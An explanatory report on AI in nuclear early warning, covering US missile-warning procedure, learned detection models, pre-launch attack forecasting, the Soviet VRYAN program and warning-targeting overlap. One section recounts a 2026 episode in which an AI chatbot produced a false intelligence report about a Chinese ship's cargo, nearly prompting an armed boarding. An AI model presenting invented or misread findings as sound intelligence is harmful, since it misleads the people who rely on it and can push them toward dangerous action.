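# Regulating AI in Nuclear Early Warning, Missile Detection and Attack Characterisation

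## How nuclear missile warning works and where AI enters it

Nuclear early warning is how a state learns that an opponent is preparing or has begun a nuclear attack, and tells its leaders. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders direct nuclear forces. American NC3 has about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Satellites and radars supply the signals, crews in a few command centres interpret them, and their assessment can reach the President within minutes.

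Missile warning can fail through false alarms or missed attacks. A false alarm reports an attack or launch that is not happening, and could lead a President to fire at a country that has fired nothing. A missed attack leaves leaders unaware of missiles already on their way. Computers have helped crews avoid both errors since the 1950s, mostly by applying rules that engineers wrote in advance. Militaries now want to add software that learns from data and, further up the warning chain, software that summarises and advises. Whether governments should permit this depends a good deal on where in the chain the software is used, because a program that sorts heat signatures can fail in quite different ways from one that prepares briefings for a general.

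### From the launch to the President

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command for nuclear forces, set out the American procedure in unusual detail in Strategic Instruction 534-16. It issued the instruction in September 2011 and released a redacted copy in 2018 after a freedom-of-information request. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, works through its 111 pages and cautions that STRATCOM may have superseded it, though he thinks the basic design still holds. The instruction also covers the Defense Support Program satellites, which first flew in 1970 and are no longer in service. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reported that the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026.

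Suppose Russia fires an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) at the United States. Its engines burn for four to seven minutes, a period called the boost phase. About one minute after launch, an American infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust plume, according to a timeline from Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons. The satellite belongs to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which the United States began to deploy in 2011. Some SBIRS satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, turning with the Earth, and others follow long elliptical orbits. The United States is preparing a replacement, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, and the Pentagon plans to follow it with a much larger number of satellites in low and medium orbits.

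The satellite detects heat from many sources besides missiles. Its data go to a ground station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where software and crews turn them into an event report. The Space Force is also changing this ground software. In September 2025 a squadron at Buckley accepted new data processing from a programme called FORGE, according to Space Operations Command, which then ran the Space Force's warning units. Space Systems Command, which buys the service's equipment, expects that by early 2027 FORGE will support the squadron responsible for round-the-clock missile warning.

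Once the engines burn out, the plume disappears and the missile coasts through space. Radar covers this middle part of the flight. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists early-warning radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, which track the missile and reinforce the satellite data. A newer radar at Clear, Alaska, can tell warheads from the harmless objects that travel with them. Combat Forces Command, the Space Force branch that now operates the warning sensors, accepted it for missile warning in December 2025. Separate detectors on satellites register nuclear explosions, so commanders can confirm whether a warhead has gone off.

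Confirming an attack with both infrared and radar is the standard example of dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service defines as using "two independent information sources using different physical principles". Because the sensors rely on different physics, they should not make the same mistake. Glare that causes a false infrared detection, for example, returns no radar echo. Two infrared satellites that view one plume from different angles, which STRATCOM calls stereo coverage, locate a missile more precisely but do not meet the definition. Dual phenomenology is also not available everywhere at all times. In the 2011 instruction, STRATCOM graded infrared and radar coverage separately, with green for a system that covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area and red for one that covers less than 25 per cent. The protection also depends on keeping the two data streams separate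 after they leave the sensors, since one faulty program that processes both could corrupt both.

The reports go to the command centre of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attack on North America. Staff at its Missile and Space Domain desk correlate the reports, work out the characteristics of the attack and make a recommendation to NORAD's commander, who validates and assesses the event and warns both governments. STRATCOM takes over the assessment if the responsible command cannot make it. Commanders share what they know in a series of conferences, with higher levels for more serious threats. Very few events reach the higher levels. In the Cold War figures that Hayes reproduces, only six led to a threat assessment conference. If the assessment is that missiles are coming, the President receives it together with the options for response.

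### Detection, discrimination, notification

STRATCOM's instruction divides missile warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from background noise, such as aurora and solar glare, and from the satellites already in orbit. Discrimination means separating events that threaten American interests from those that do not, based on their location, direction of flight and similar features. Notification means sending the results to command centres, by computer link or voice, with enough detail about who, what, when and where for a commander to make a decision.

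Each role produces some anomalous reports. STRATCOM treats their rate as adjustable but adds that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". In detection, this is because a sensor set to respond to fainter plumes will catch more real launches but also more glare, and raising the threshold reduces both. Better software can reduce the number of missed launches for a given number of false reports, but it cannot remove the trade-off.

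The threshold is therefore a policy choice, and STRATCOM has set it differently for different users. Troops within range of short-range missiles get the fastest possible report, which the instruction terms "assured" warning, and STRATCOM accepts more false reports as a result. Warning of an attack on North America has to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. The two services share satellites and ground equipment. Hayes finds the constant demand for unambiguous information hard to reconcile with real conditions, in which data are usually degraded, and STRATCOM's own procedures for the regional service support this view. They provide for false reports, missed missiles, one missile reported as two, and missiles assigned to the wrong type. To prevent accidental release, they also require an operator to take two separate actions before a report goes out, though a site commander may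 waive this requirement in a crisis.

"Strategic warning" can mean two things in this literature. One is notice that missiles are in flight towards the country, which arrives minutes or tens of minutes before impact. The other is notice, mostly from intelligence, that an enemy is about to start a war, which arrives hours or days ahead. The definition in the 2011 instruction covers times from minutes to longer than days, so it doesn't separate the two, as a reviewer of Hayes's analysis pointed out. The difference matters for AI because the first kind of warning relies on plumes and radar tracks, while the second relies on troop movements, photographs and intercepted messages. Pre-launch detection is a clearer name for the search for signs of preparation. Missile detection and attack characterisation (judging how many missiles are flying, of what type, from where and towards what) cover what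 happens after launch.

### How many minutes

An ICBM travels between Russia and the United States in less than thirty minutes. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risk, American forces need two minutes after an order to launch ICBMs and twelve to launch missiles from submarines. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes, respectively, for warning and decision combined. Detection, assessment and briefing take up much of that time. According to analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the President would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. A separate Nuclear Threat Initiative timeline allows two or three minutes at best for weighing the options.

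Submarines can fire from much closer. The flight time depends on where the submarine is, but a common rough estimate is ten to fifteen minutes, and a missile fired from near the coast could take less. A declassified 1975 Project RAND report, in a collection by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, estimated that American Minuteman ICBMs would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a President's decision. Subtracting those seven minutes from a ten to fifteen minute flight would leave three to eight minutes to detect the launch, assess it and decide what to do.

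These deadlines matter most to a state that practises launch on warning, which means firing its own missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. American sources also call this launch under attack. Launching early is attractive because silos cannot move, so ICBMs left in them may be destroyed. As early as 1968, a history by Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and ICBMs, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. The option entered the American war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

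A US President could delay the response to a missile attack because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, bombers can leave their bases early and missiles on submarines might survive an attack on American territory. The tightest deadline therefore comes from the wish to launch the land-based missiles before they are destroyed. This matters when deciding how much reliability to give up for an AI tool that produces warning a minute sooner.

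### Three kinds of software

Writers on NC3 use "AI" for at least three kinds of software. In rule-based automation, people write the conditions, such as reporting a launch if a heat source has a certain brightness and moves in a certain way. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace why. A learned model is trained on data, usually many examples that people have labelled, and nobody writes down the rule it applies. Large language models are learned models trained on enormous quantities of text to produce text, so they are suited to summarising reports, answering questions and proposing options.

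Rule-based automation is old and certainly in use. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, trace it to the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment of the late 1950s, a computer network that correlated radar tracks of approaching bombers and directed interceptors towards them. According to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, missile warning systems still rely on rules to identify a launch and its trajectory before people validate the result. The 2011 instruction contains a simpler example. Each event report travels by a fast link and by a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, so software at the receiving centre has to identify and discard the second copy to avoid entering the same missile twice.

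The best-documented attempt to add a machine-learning model to the American warning chain is software that sorts satellite data. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an official Space Force account, describes crews who track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Those figures imply five or six real events a month, far fewer than the six to twenty missiles that Hayes gives for a single quiet shift at Buckley, so the two counts probably use different definitions. The new software, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, compares dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, with patterns learned from operational records, and marks the track as real or false.

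Public accounts do not make clear what happens to a track the software marks as false. The Space Force says the software is meant to reduce the number of false events that reach operators. An executive of Northrop Grumman, the company that was developing it, told the defence news outlet C4ISRNET that the software would show a doubtful track to the operator, who would decide. The difference matters for safety because operators cannot overrule the software if it removes a track before they see it. The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025, but there is no public confirmation that it did.

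Further along the warning chain, NORAD uses a tool called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for human operators, who have used it to assess threats faster. Mishra and Reiner count it among the machine-learning systems that support early warning, but nothing in their account suggests that it automatically determines whether a launch has happened.

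Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Pentagon asked industry in September 2026 for software that would fuse radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into alerts, each with a confidence score. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office behind the request, wants results displayed within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. It also wants the alerts to be usable with an analyst in the loop, with a person only supervising, or with full automation. The request covers space and missile threats in general, and no role in nuclear warning has been announced. But the same product could serve all three arrangements, and the user's configuration would determine which one applied.

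The record is thinnest for language models. Mishra and Reiner write that many NC3 systems use older statistical and rule-based methods, and that language processing could scan diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. They add that such tools often do this already, but they name none. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) collects statements by American generals, including General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM. In October 2024 Cotton described AI-enabled decision-support tools as under development. A month later he said he would like to bring a President worked-out options in a couple of minutes, where the staff might now need a couple of hours. He did not say what kind of model would do this, and he insisted that people would make the decisions. In its 2025 statement to Congress, STRATCOM promised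 that a person would stay involved in every step critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" covers at least part of the warning chain, though how much is open to argument.

The table places the three kinds of software along the American chain.

| Link | Rule-based automation | Learned models | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
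| Intelligence before a launch | Long-standing use to combine data (McDonnell and colleagues) | Image recognition for mobile launchers: almost certainly in pursuit as of 2023 (McDonnell and colleagues) | Language processing to help analysts: probably under study as of 2023; no named system |
| Satellite data and ground processing | In use (Mishra and Reiner) | False-track software: planned for 2025, entry into service unconfirmed (Sodders) | No public plan |
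| Radar tracking | In use (Mishra and Reiner) | No confirmed use in warning | No public plan |
| Warning centre | In use to combine sensor data (McDonnell and colleagues) | Pathfinder in use for a common picture; confidence-scored alerts sought in 2026 (Peck) | Possible part of the 2026 request, which covers intelligence reports |
| Command assessment and briefing of the leader | In use for passing messages | Decision-support tools in development, type undisclosed (Trevithick) | Possible part of the same tools; no confirmed use |

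### Russia and China

Russia's warning system follows the same broad plan as the American one, with infrared satellites and large ground radars, and China has been building up both. Neither government publishes anything like the STRATCOM instruction, so comparisons of their software rely on inference. McDonnell and colleagues studied open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin. They judged it very likely (80 to 95 per cent on their scale) that Russia was upgrading its warning radars with AI to measure and assess incoming threats. They thought it almost certain that Russia's National Defence Management Centre already used AI-enabled modelling of the political and military situation for longer-term strategic warning. They put the chance that China was pursuing AI for early warning and attack characterisation at roughly even. They were sure that the United States used older, classic AI to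 combine sensor data, but unsure whether it had gone beyond that. Their research ended in early 2022, before the present generation of language models, and Russian and Chinese practice may since have changed a lot without outsiders being able to document it.

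## Looking for signs of attack before a launch

A state that intends to start a nuclear war usually has to prepare for it. It may drive mobile launchers out of their garrisons, load bombers, send more submarines to sea than usual, or move its leaders to shelters. In pre-launch detection, analysts look for these signs hours or weeks before a launch. Satellites photograph bases and ports, and some use radar, which works at night and through cloud. Listening posts intercept radio and telephone traffic, and spies report on what officials are doing. Analysts now also use open data, including commercial satellite pictures, social media and the positions that ships and aircraft broadcast to avoid collisions.

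### From pictures to probabilities

AI is best at finding objects in images. In a 2017 study, Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained an image-recognition model on pictures of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites and used it to search a large area of south-eastern China. Analysts who checked the model's suggestions finished in about 42 minutes, compared with some 60 hours for a search by eye, and were about as accurate. Those sites were fixed and had a recognisable layout, which made them much easier to find than a launcher that moves or sits in a shed.

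Software can also look for changes. With a long record of a garrison, it can detect that half the usual vehicles are missing. The same approach works for text and signals. Linda Weissgold, a former deputy director of analysis at the CIA, told Fortune (2024) that the agency already used algorithms to call in analysts outside working hours. Because the details were classified, the analysts could be told only that there was something they needed to come in and look at.

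Forecasting systems are more ambitious because they combine many signs into a judgement about what an opponent will do next, which they may express as a probability. An analyst can check an alert about missing vehicles by ordering another photograph, but no photograph can confirm a 15 per cent chance of attack this week. To check that figure, the analyst would have to know which signs went into it, how much weight each had, and whether similar figures had been right in the past.

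Companies already sell such forecasts. Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley firm, uses more than 5,000 streams of data in 250 languages, collected over more than ten years. The firm says it put the chance of a full Russian invasion of Ukraine at 80 per cent four months in advance, and that it alerts government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, told Fortune that predicting adversaries' actions could be one of the biggest shifts ever in national security.

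Chinese firms make similar claims about American forces. MizarVision says it followed the American build-up "months in advance" of the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and quickly located American equipment in the Middle East before the 2026 war with Iran. It did not answer questions from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and does not disclose where its data come from. Another firm, Jing'an, says that within a few days it locked onto more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 military-related movements. According to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, American officials and former intelligence analysts doubt some of these firms' claims about defeating stealth.

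None of these claims is a test of forecasting accuracy. An 80 per cent forecast that comes true is encouraging, but a firm that makes many forecasts will get some of them right. Customers also need to see the ones that were wrong, including how often Rhombus Power gave an 80 per cent chance to something that never happened. The firms have a commercial reason to publicise their successes. Tracking a build-up is also easier than predicting an attack, because a government can assemble forces to threaten, bargain or train, and may not have decided which.

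### Why forecasts of nuclear attack are so hard to test

States test missiles and launch space rockets every month, so crews can check missile detection against real events by comparing infrared satellite reports with radar data. There is almost no comparable data for detecting a nuclear attack before launch. The only nuclear attacks in history took place in August 1945, when only one side had nuclear weapons and aircraft delivered them. Developers can train AI systems on conventional invasions, exercises, missile tests and war games, but nobody knows how closely the preparations for a nuclear attack would resemble any of these.

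The historical record is only a weak test of models that estimate the risk of nuclear attack. By December 2026 the world had gone roughly 29,700 days since Nagasaki without a nuclear attack. When an event fails to occur in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its probability, with 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*n*, which here is about one in 10,000 per day. A model that put the average risk at one in 1,000 per day would have predicted about thirty attacks, so it is clearly wrong. But the record cannot show whether an estimate of one in 20,000 is better than an estimate of one in a million. Even this calculation overstates how much the record can settle, because it treats all days alike. A warning system matters most in a crisis, and there have been very few days of serious nuclear crisis.

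Preparations for war also look like exercises, sometimes because a government wants them to. Egypt used an annual exercise as cover to assemble its forces for the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. Russia described its build-up around Ukraine in 2021 and early 2022 as training. Satellites clearly showed the troops, but several European governments still doubted that Russia would invade. A nuclear exercise may be even harder to distinguish from preparations for an attack, because it rehearses the steps that a real attack would require.

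An opponent can also deceive the software. It can put out decoys, keep launchers under cover, or move vehicles so often that their movements no longer indicate anything. Open data are especially easy to manipulate, since a ship's crew can switch off the transponder or broadcast a false position. A state planning an attack may try to make its preparations look routine, and one that wants to frighten an opponent may stage preparations for an attack it does not intend. A third party might try to make two enemies suspect each other. A model trained on past behaviour has no particular protection against an opponent who has worked out what it responds to.

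If leaders respond to a model's warning and no attack follows, the developers cannot tell whether the warning was a false alarm or the response prevented the attack. Israel mobilised in the spring of 1973 because it feared an Egyptian attack, and none came. Egypt may have been deterred or may not have been ready, but the episode strengthened the position of officials who thought war unlikely, and Egypt attacked that October. Because such attacks are rare, most alerts of an imminent attack will probably be false, even from a good system.

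### The Soviet VRYAN program

The Soviet Union tried to use a computer to calculate the danger of a nuclear attack more than forty years ago. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced a worldwide intelligence operation to look for signs that the United States was preparing to strike first. The operation was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian words for a sudden nuclear missile attack. Western writers often use the same name for a computer program that the KGB developed around the end of the 1970s.

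The best-known account of the program is a secret 1990 study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House on intelligence. The US government released the study in 2015 with many passages removed. According to the board, the program held about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political information. It gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and calculated a score for the Soviet Union. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 to 70. By 1984 its score had reportedly fallen to 45, and below 40 the KGB could no longer have guaranteed Soviet security.

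The score measured relative strength, not whether American crews were loading missiles. The KGB's experts assumed that the United States would be tempted to attack if its lead was large enough. If that assumption was wrong, more accurate data would not have helped. Soviet experts had also chosen the factors partly by looking back to the Second World War, which began for their country with a surprise invasion. A modern machine-learning model could avoid this mistake by taking its weights from data, but it would still need examples of decisions to start a nuclear war.

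KGB officers abroad collected the more immediate signs. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later published some of their instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Officers had to watch for lights on late in government buildings, unusual movements by officials and blood drives. They were also supposed to monitor the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid. Gordievsky recalled that many officers did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated these reports as evidence of a coming attack. Documents from the Stasi, the East German security service, show that the system was still growing in the mid-1980s, and one KGB catalogue from that period lists 292 indicators.

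Historians disagree about how much the Soviet search for signs of attack mattered in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. The advisory board concluded that Soviet leaders may really have feared an attack, and that the United States may have put relations "on a hair trigger" without knowing it. Nate Jones, who obtained many of the documents while at the National Security Archive, also takes the danger seriously. In a May 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts had judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the RYAN operation was still being put together in 1983 and that the Soviet leadership did not expect an attack during the exercise.

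The evidence for the alert is stronger than the evidence that VRYAN caused it. Historians have not shown that the computer's score led to any particular military order in 1983. The documents do support a more modest point about design, which is that the KGB told its officers what to look for, rewarded them for finding it, and put their reports into a system that had no reliable way of showing that no attack was being prepared.

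### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN on 18 September that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report wrongly identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.

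Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off. They found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined open-source information with classified intercepts to answer. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the chatbot's answer in the usual format for intelligence reports. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

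All of this comes from four anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond. The published accounts do not name the chatbot or explain exactly how it went wrong. It might have invented a detail, misread a document or drawn a bad inference from accurate data, and each error would need a different remedy. The claim that the episode almost started a war is one source's opinion. Boarding the Chinese ship would have been serious, but nobody knows how China would have reacted.

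Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the Defence Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in the American strike on Minab, Iran. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the letter is based on public reports and does not independently confirm either failure.

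The case is relevant to pre-launch detection, which depends on the same sort of written intelligence report, even though the ship was not part of a nuclear attack and no missile-warning system was involved. When software combines open data and intercepts in one paragraph, a commander may think that two sources agree, although a single program has interpreted both. The report's ordinary format made this harder to spot. Automation bias may have played a part, but some readers may not have known there was any machine output to question.

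A human check did stop the operation, though late, which counts in favour of the existing safeguards. It worked because officials went back to the original intelligence and a ship moves slowly enough to give them time to do so. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. The amount of machine-written intelligence is likely to grow. The CIA has produced its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), and its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

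### When warning tools can also find targets

Pre-launch detection has a second danger, even if the software makes no mistakes. A state has to know where missile launchers normally are to notice that they have left their garrison. If it can then follow them, it has much of the information it would need to destroy them. The opponent cannot tell whether the state wants this information for warning or for a first strike, and the state could change its mind.

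Companies and militaries already treat warning and targeting as closely related. Fortune reported that Primer AI, an American company that offers to detect early signals of breaking events in 100 languages, also lists targeting among the uses of its technology. MizarVision says it can follow the transport of American medium-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific "in real time", which would be useful for both noticing a deployment and attacking it. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and found it pursuing AI for command, intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting. These requests show what the military wants to buy, but some of the products may never work.

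Warning of an attack requires less complete tracking of launchers than a disarming first strike does. A warning system can miss many launchers and still detect that an unusual number have moved. A first strike has to find nearly all of them, because even a few survivors could destroy several cities. If a country has 100 launchers and its opponent has a 95 per cent chance of locating each one, independently of the others, five would escape on average. The chance of finding all 100 would be about 0.6 per cent, before counting weapons that miss or launchers that move while the weapons are in flight. In practice the chances are not independent, since one discovery about how launchers operate might expose many of them at once. Even so, a tool that is very good for warning can fall far short of what a disarming strike requires.

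Specialists disagree about how well this protects the side that is hiding its forces. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Edward Geist, in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), has more confidence in deception and thinks AI could help the side hiding forces as well as the side looking for them. They disagree partly about which side will adapt faster, which peacetime evidence cannot settle.

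China has particular reason to worry about this because its arsenal is smaller than the American one and relies heavily on land-based missiles, many of them mobile. In November 2026, The New York Times reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies that bear on this fear. The number of studies is good evidence that Chinese specialists take the problem seriously. It is weaker evidence about government policy, since researchers may exaggerate a threat to win funding or attention, and it cannot show that American tools can find the missiles.

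Leaders who merely fear that an enemy can find their missiles may still build more of them, disperse them earlier in a crisis or plan to launch them on warning. China is already moving towards launch on warning, partly for other reasons. According to a Pentagon report summarised by Erickson (2025), a specialist on the Chinese military at the US Naval War College, China's early-warning counterstrike posture includes detecting an ICBM within 90 seconds and raising an alert within three to four minutes. China has also loaded more than 100 silos and trained for rapid launches in December 2024. The summary does not attribute any of this to fear of AI. But American tools that made Chinese missiles seem easier to find would add to the pressure for such a posture, and so might shorten the time both countries have to check a warning.

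### What a government could do with more time

The argument for pre-launch detection is still strong. After a launch, a President has only minutes to decide how to respond. A warning that comes days earlier leaves time to check whether it is wrong, call the other government, ask allies what they know, send an envoy or stop an exercise that is causing alarm.

The Cuban missile crisis is the clearest example of early detection giving leaders time to think. An American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba on 14 October 1962. President Kennedy saw the evidence two days later and discussed it in secret for most of a week before he announced a naval blockade. Several advisers who first favoured air strikes had time to reconsider, and the two governments went on to negotiate the removal of the missiles. Faster image analysis would help in a similar case if leaders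 used the extra time to think. In Ukraine, by contrast, the United States had months of warning and used them to send the CIA's director to Moscow and publish intelligence about Russian plans, but Russia still invaded.

Good surveillance can also calm a crisis. If a government can see that the other side's bombers are on the ground and its launchers are in their garrisons, it has less reason to fear a surprise attack. This only works if the system can report the absence of preparations as readily as their presence and officials believe its reports.

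How leaders react to a warning may matter more than how early it comes. A government that receives a high estimate of attack may disperse its own bombers and launchers as a precaution. The opponent's software will classify this as preparation for an attack and raise its own estimate. Two automated systems that monitor each other could repeat this cycle several times before diplomats have arranged a call. Thomas Schelling described the underlying problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which is that each side may be tempted to strike mainly because it thinks the other is tempted.

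In November 1983 Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned that Soviet forces were raising their readiness during Able Archer. He advised against raising American readiness in response. The advisory board later called the decision fortunate but ill-informed, because Perroots did not know how worried the Soviets might be. A forecasting system with access to the same reports could well have advised the opposite, and an American alert would have given the KGB's officers another sign to report to Moscow.

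## Detecting a missile launch

Once an opponent has fired a missile, crews can measure its plume and radar echo. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates that a sensor on a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, would receive a signal from an ICBM plume roughly 780,000 times stronger than the sensor's own noise. Even a detector set so that noise triggers it only once in a million tests would almost never miss the plume.

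That calculation compares the plume with electronic noise alone. The difficulty is telling the plume from other bright things in real images, such as sunlit clouds, gas flares and fires. The old Defense Support Program satellites also picked up volcanic eruptions, as Albon noted. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a US Senate investigation, counted how often American command posts had to make this distinction. In 1979 they held 78 conferences about detections that might threaten North America and another 1,544 for routine reasons, from harmless events to changes in the positioning of the sensors.

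### From raw image to warning

Militaries keep their detection software secret, but the general method is well known, and civilian satellites that look for wildfires use a similar one. The software starts with a frame, a grid of brightness values. It corrects known sensor defects, estimates how bright each pixel would be if nothing unusual were there, and subtracts the estimate. A rule-based program makes this estimate from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames. Any pixel whose remaining brightness exceeds a set margin becomes a candidate event. According to *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026), operational fire detection works this way, with further rules to discard reflected sunlight and hot ground.

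A single network trained on example images can replace the background estimate and the rules. It uses the surrounding scene, so it may learn to give a bright point at the edge of a cloud less weight than the same point over open sea. The wildfire developers trained their network partly on unlabelled images, by hiding parts of each image and making the network fill them in. This method would suit missile warning, because very few of the huge number of archived frames show a launch. The models take up less than a megabyte, so they can run on the satellite. But if a warning satellite sent down only its detections, crews on the ground could not check the original image.

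The software then links candidates from successive frames into a track. A rising missile accelerates along a smooth path, a fire stays roughly where it is, and a reflection shifts with the angle between the Sun and the satellite. Engineers can write these differences as rules about speed and direction. A learned model can process the whole sequence of frames at once, which helps it detect targets too faint to stand out in any single frame. *Beyond Motion Cues and Structural Sparsity* (2025) applies such a model to very weak infrared targets and to space debris. Developers can also keep the older tracking software and use a learned model only to classify the finished tracks.

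The warning system then compares each track with the signatures of known missiles, such as the brightness of the plume and how long it burns. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) lists this comparison among the ways AI could make warnings more reliable. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater already described the American system matching plumes with earlier recordings of Soviet missiles. A learned model might also recognise a familiar missile from a new angle or through thin cloud, where a system of fixed templates could need a separate entry for each case. However, engineers would find it harder to explain why the learned model had accepted a match.

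Radar processing has similar steps. The radar sends out pulses and measures the distance, direction and speed of whatever reflects them. Software discards echoes from the ground and the weather, joins the rest into tracks, and calculates whether each object will come down or stay in orbit. It can also check the tracks against a catalogue of known satellites and debris. A learned model could help distinguish a warhead from a tumbling piece of rocket by small differences in their echoes. Early radar systems made much cruder mistakes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that in 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and generated a report of a missile attack.

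Finally, an operator checks the event and releases it to the command centres. At this point a learned model can score events, change the order in which the operator sees them, or hold some back.

### What published tests have measured

Researchers outside the military test machine-learning detectors on infrared "small targets", objects that fill only a few pixels. Boyang Li and colleagues, in *Dense Nested Attention Network for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2022), tested one on NUDT-SIRST, a set of 1,327 images with computer-generated targets. Their model found nearly 99 per cent of the targets and wrongly marked about four pixels per million. A traditional filter found about 78 per cent and wrongly marked about 167 pixels per million.

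More recent comparisons use the same set and two others, NUAA-SIRST and IRSTD-1K. *FSGNet* (2026) reports that learned models raise far fewer false alarms than traditional methods in most scenes. In one scene, however, all the models missed targets except FSGNet and another model, UIUNet. *SANet* (2026) shows a complex scene in which every learned model except SANet and UIUNet raised false alarms, and a similar scene in which UIUNet raised many. Both papers present selected scenes in which their own model came out best, so these examples cannot settle which model is better. They do show that a model can do very well in one scene and badly in a similar one.

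These results carry over to missile warning only in part. The images mostly show aircraft, ships and other small objects rather than launches seen from orbit. Small error rates also add up in a warning system. If a satellite recorded a million-pixel frame every second, four false pixels per frame would amount to about 350,000 a day. Tracking would remove most of them, but the published rates do not show how many false tracks would remain. Warning crews need to know how many false events they will see in a day and how many launches the system will miss. *Beyond Motion Cues and Structural Sparsity* comes a little closer to measuring this, because it scores the detection of space debris by object as well as by pixel.

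The tests support using learned models to find faint objects in cluttered images, but they provide little evidence about whether such a model would be reliable enough to discard a possible launch.

### The American programmes

Northrop Grumman's False Track Reduction software takes the cautious approach, using a learned model to sort tracks that existing software has built. The idea won a Space Force competition in 2022 and received $3 million towards a budget of $5.4 million. According to Sodders, a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks showed that the software could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real event. *Ground Systems*, a page on Northrop Grumman's website, gives a reduction of 70 per cent, and neither source explains the difference.

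Even the higher figure, an 80 per cent reduction, would leave crews with a lot of work. If there are 1,200 false tracks for every real event, 240 would remain.

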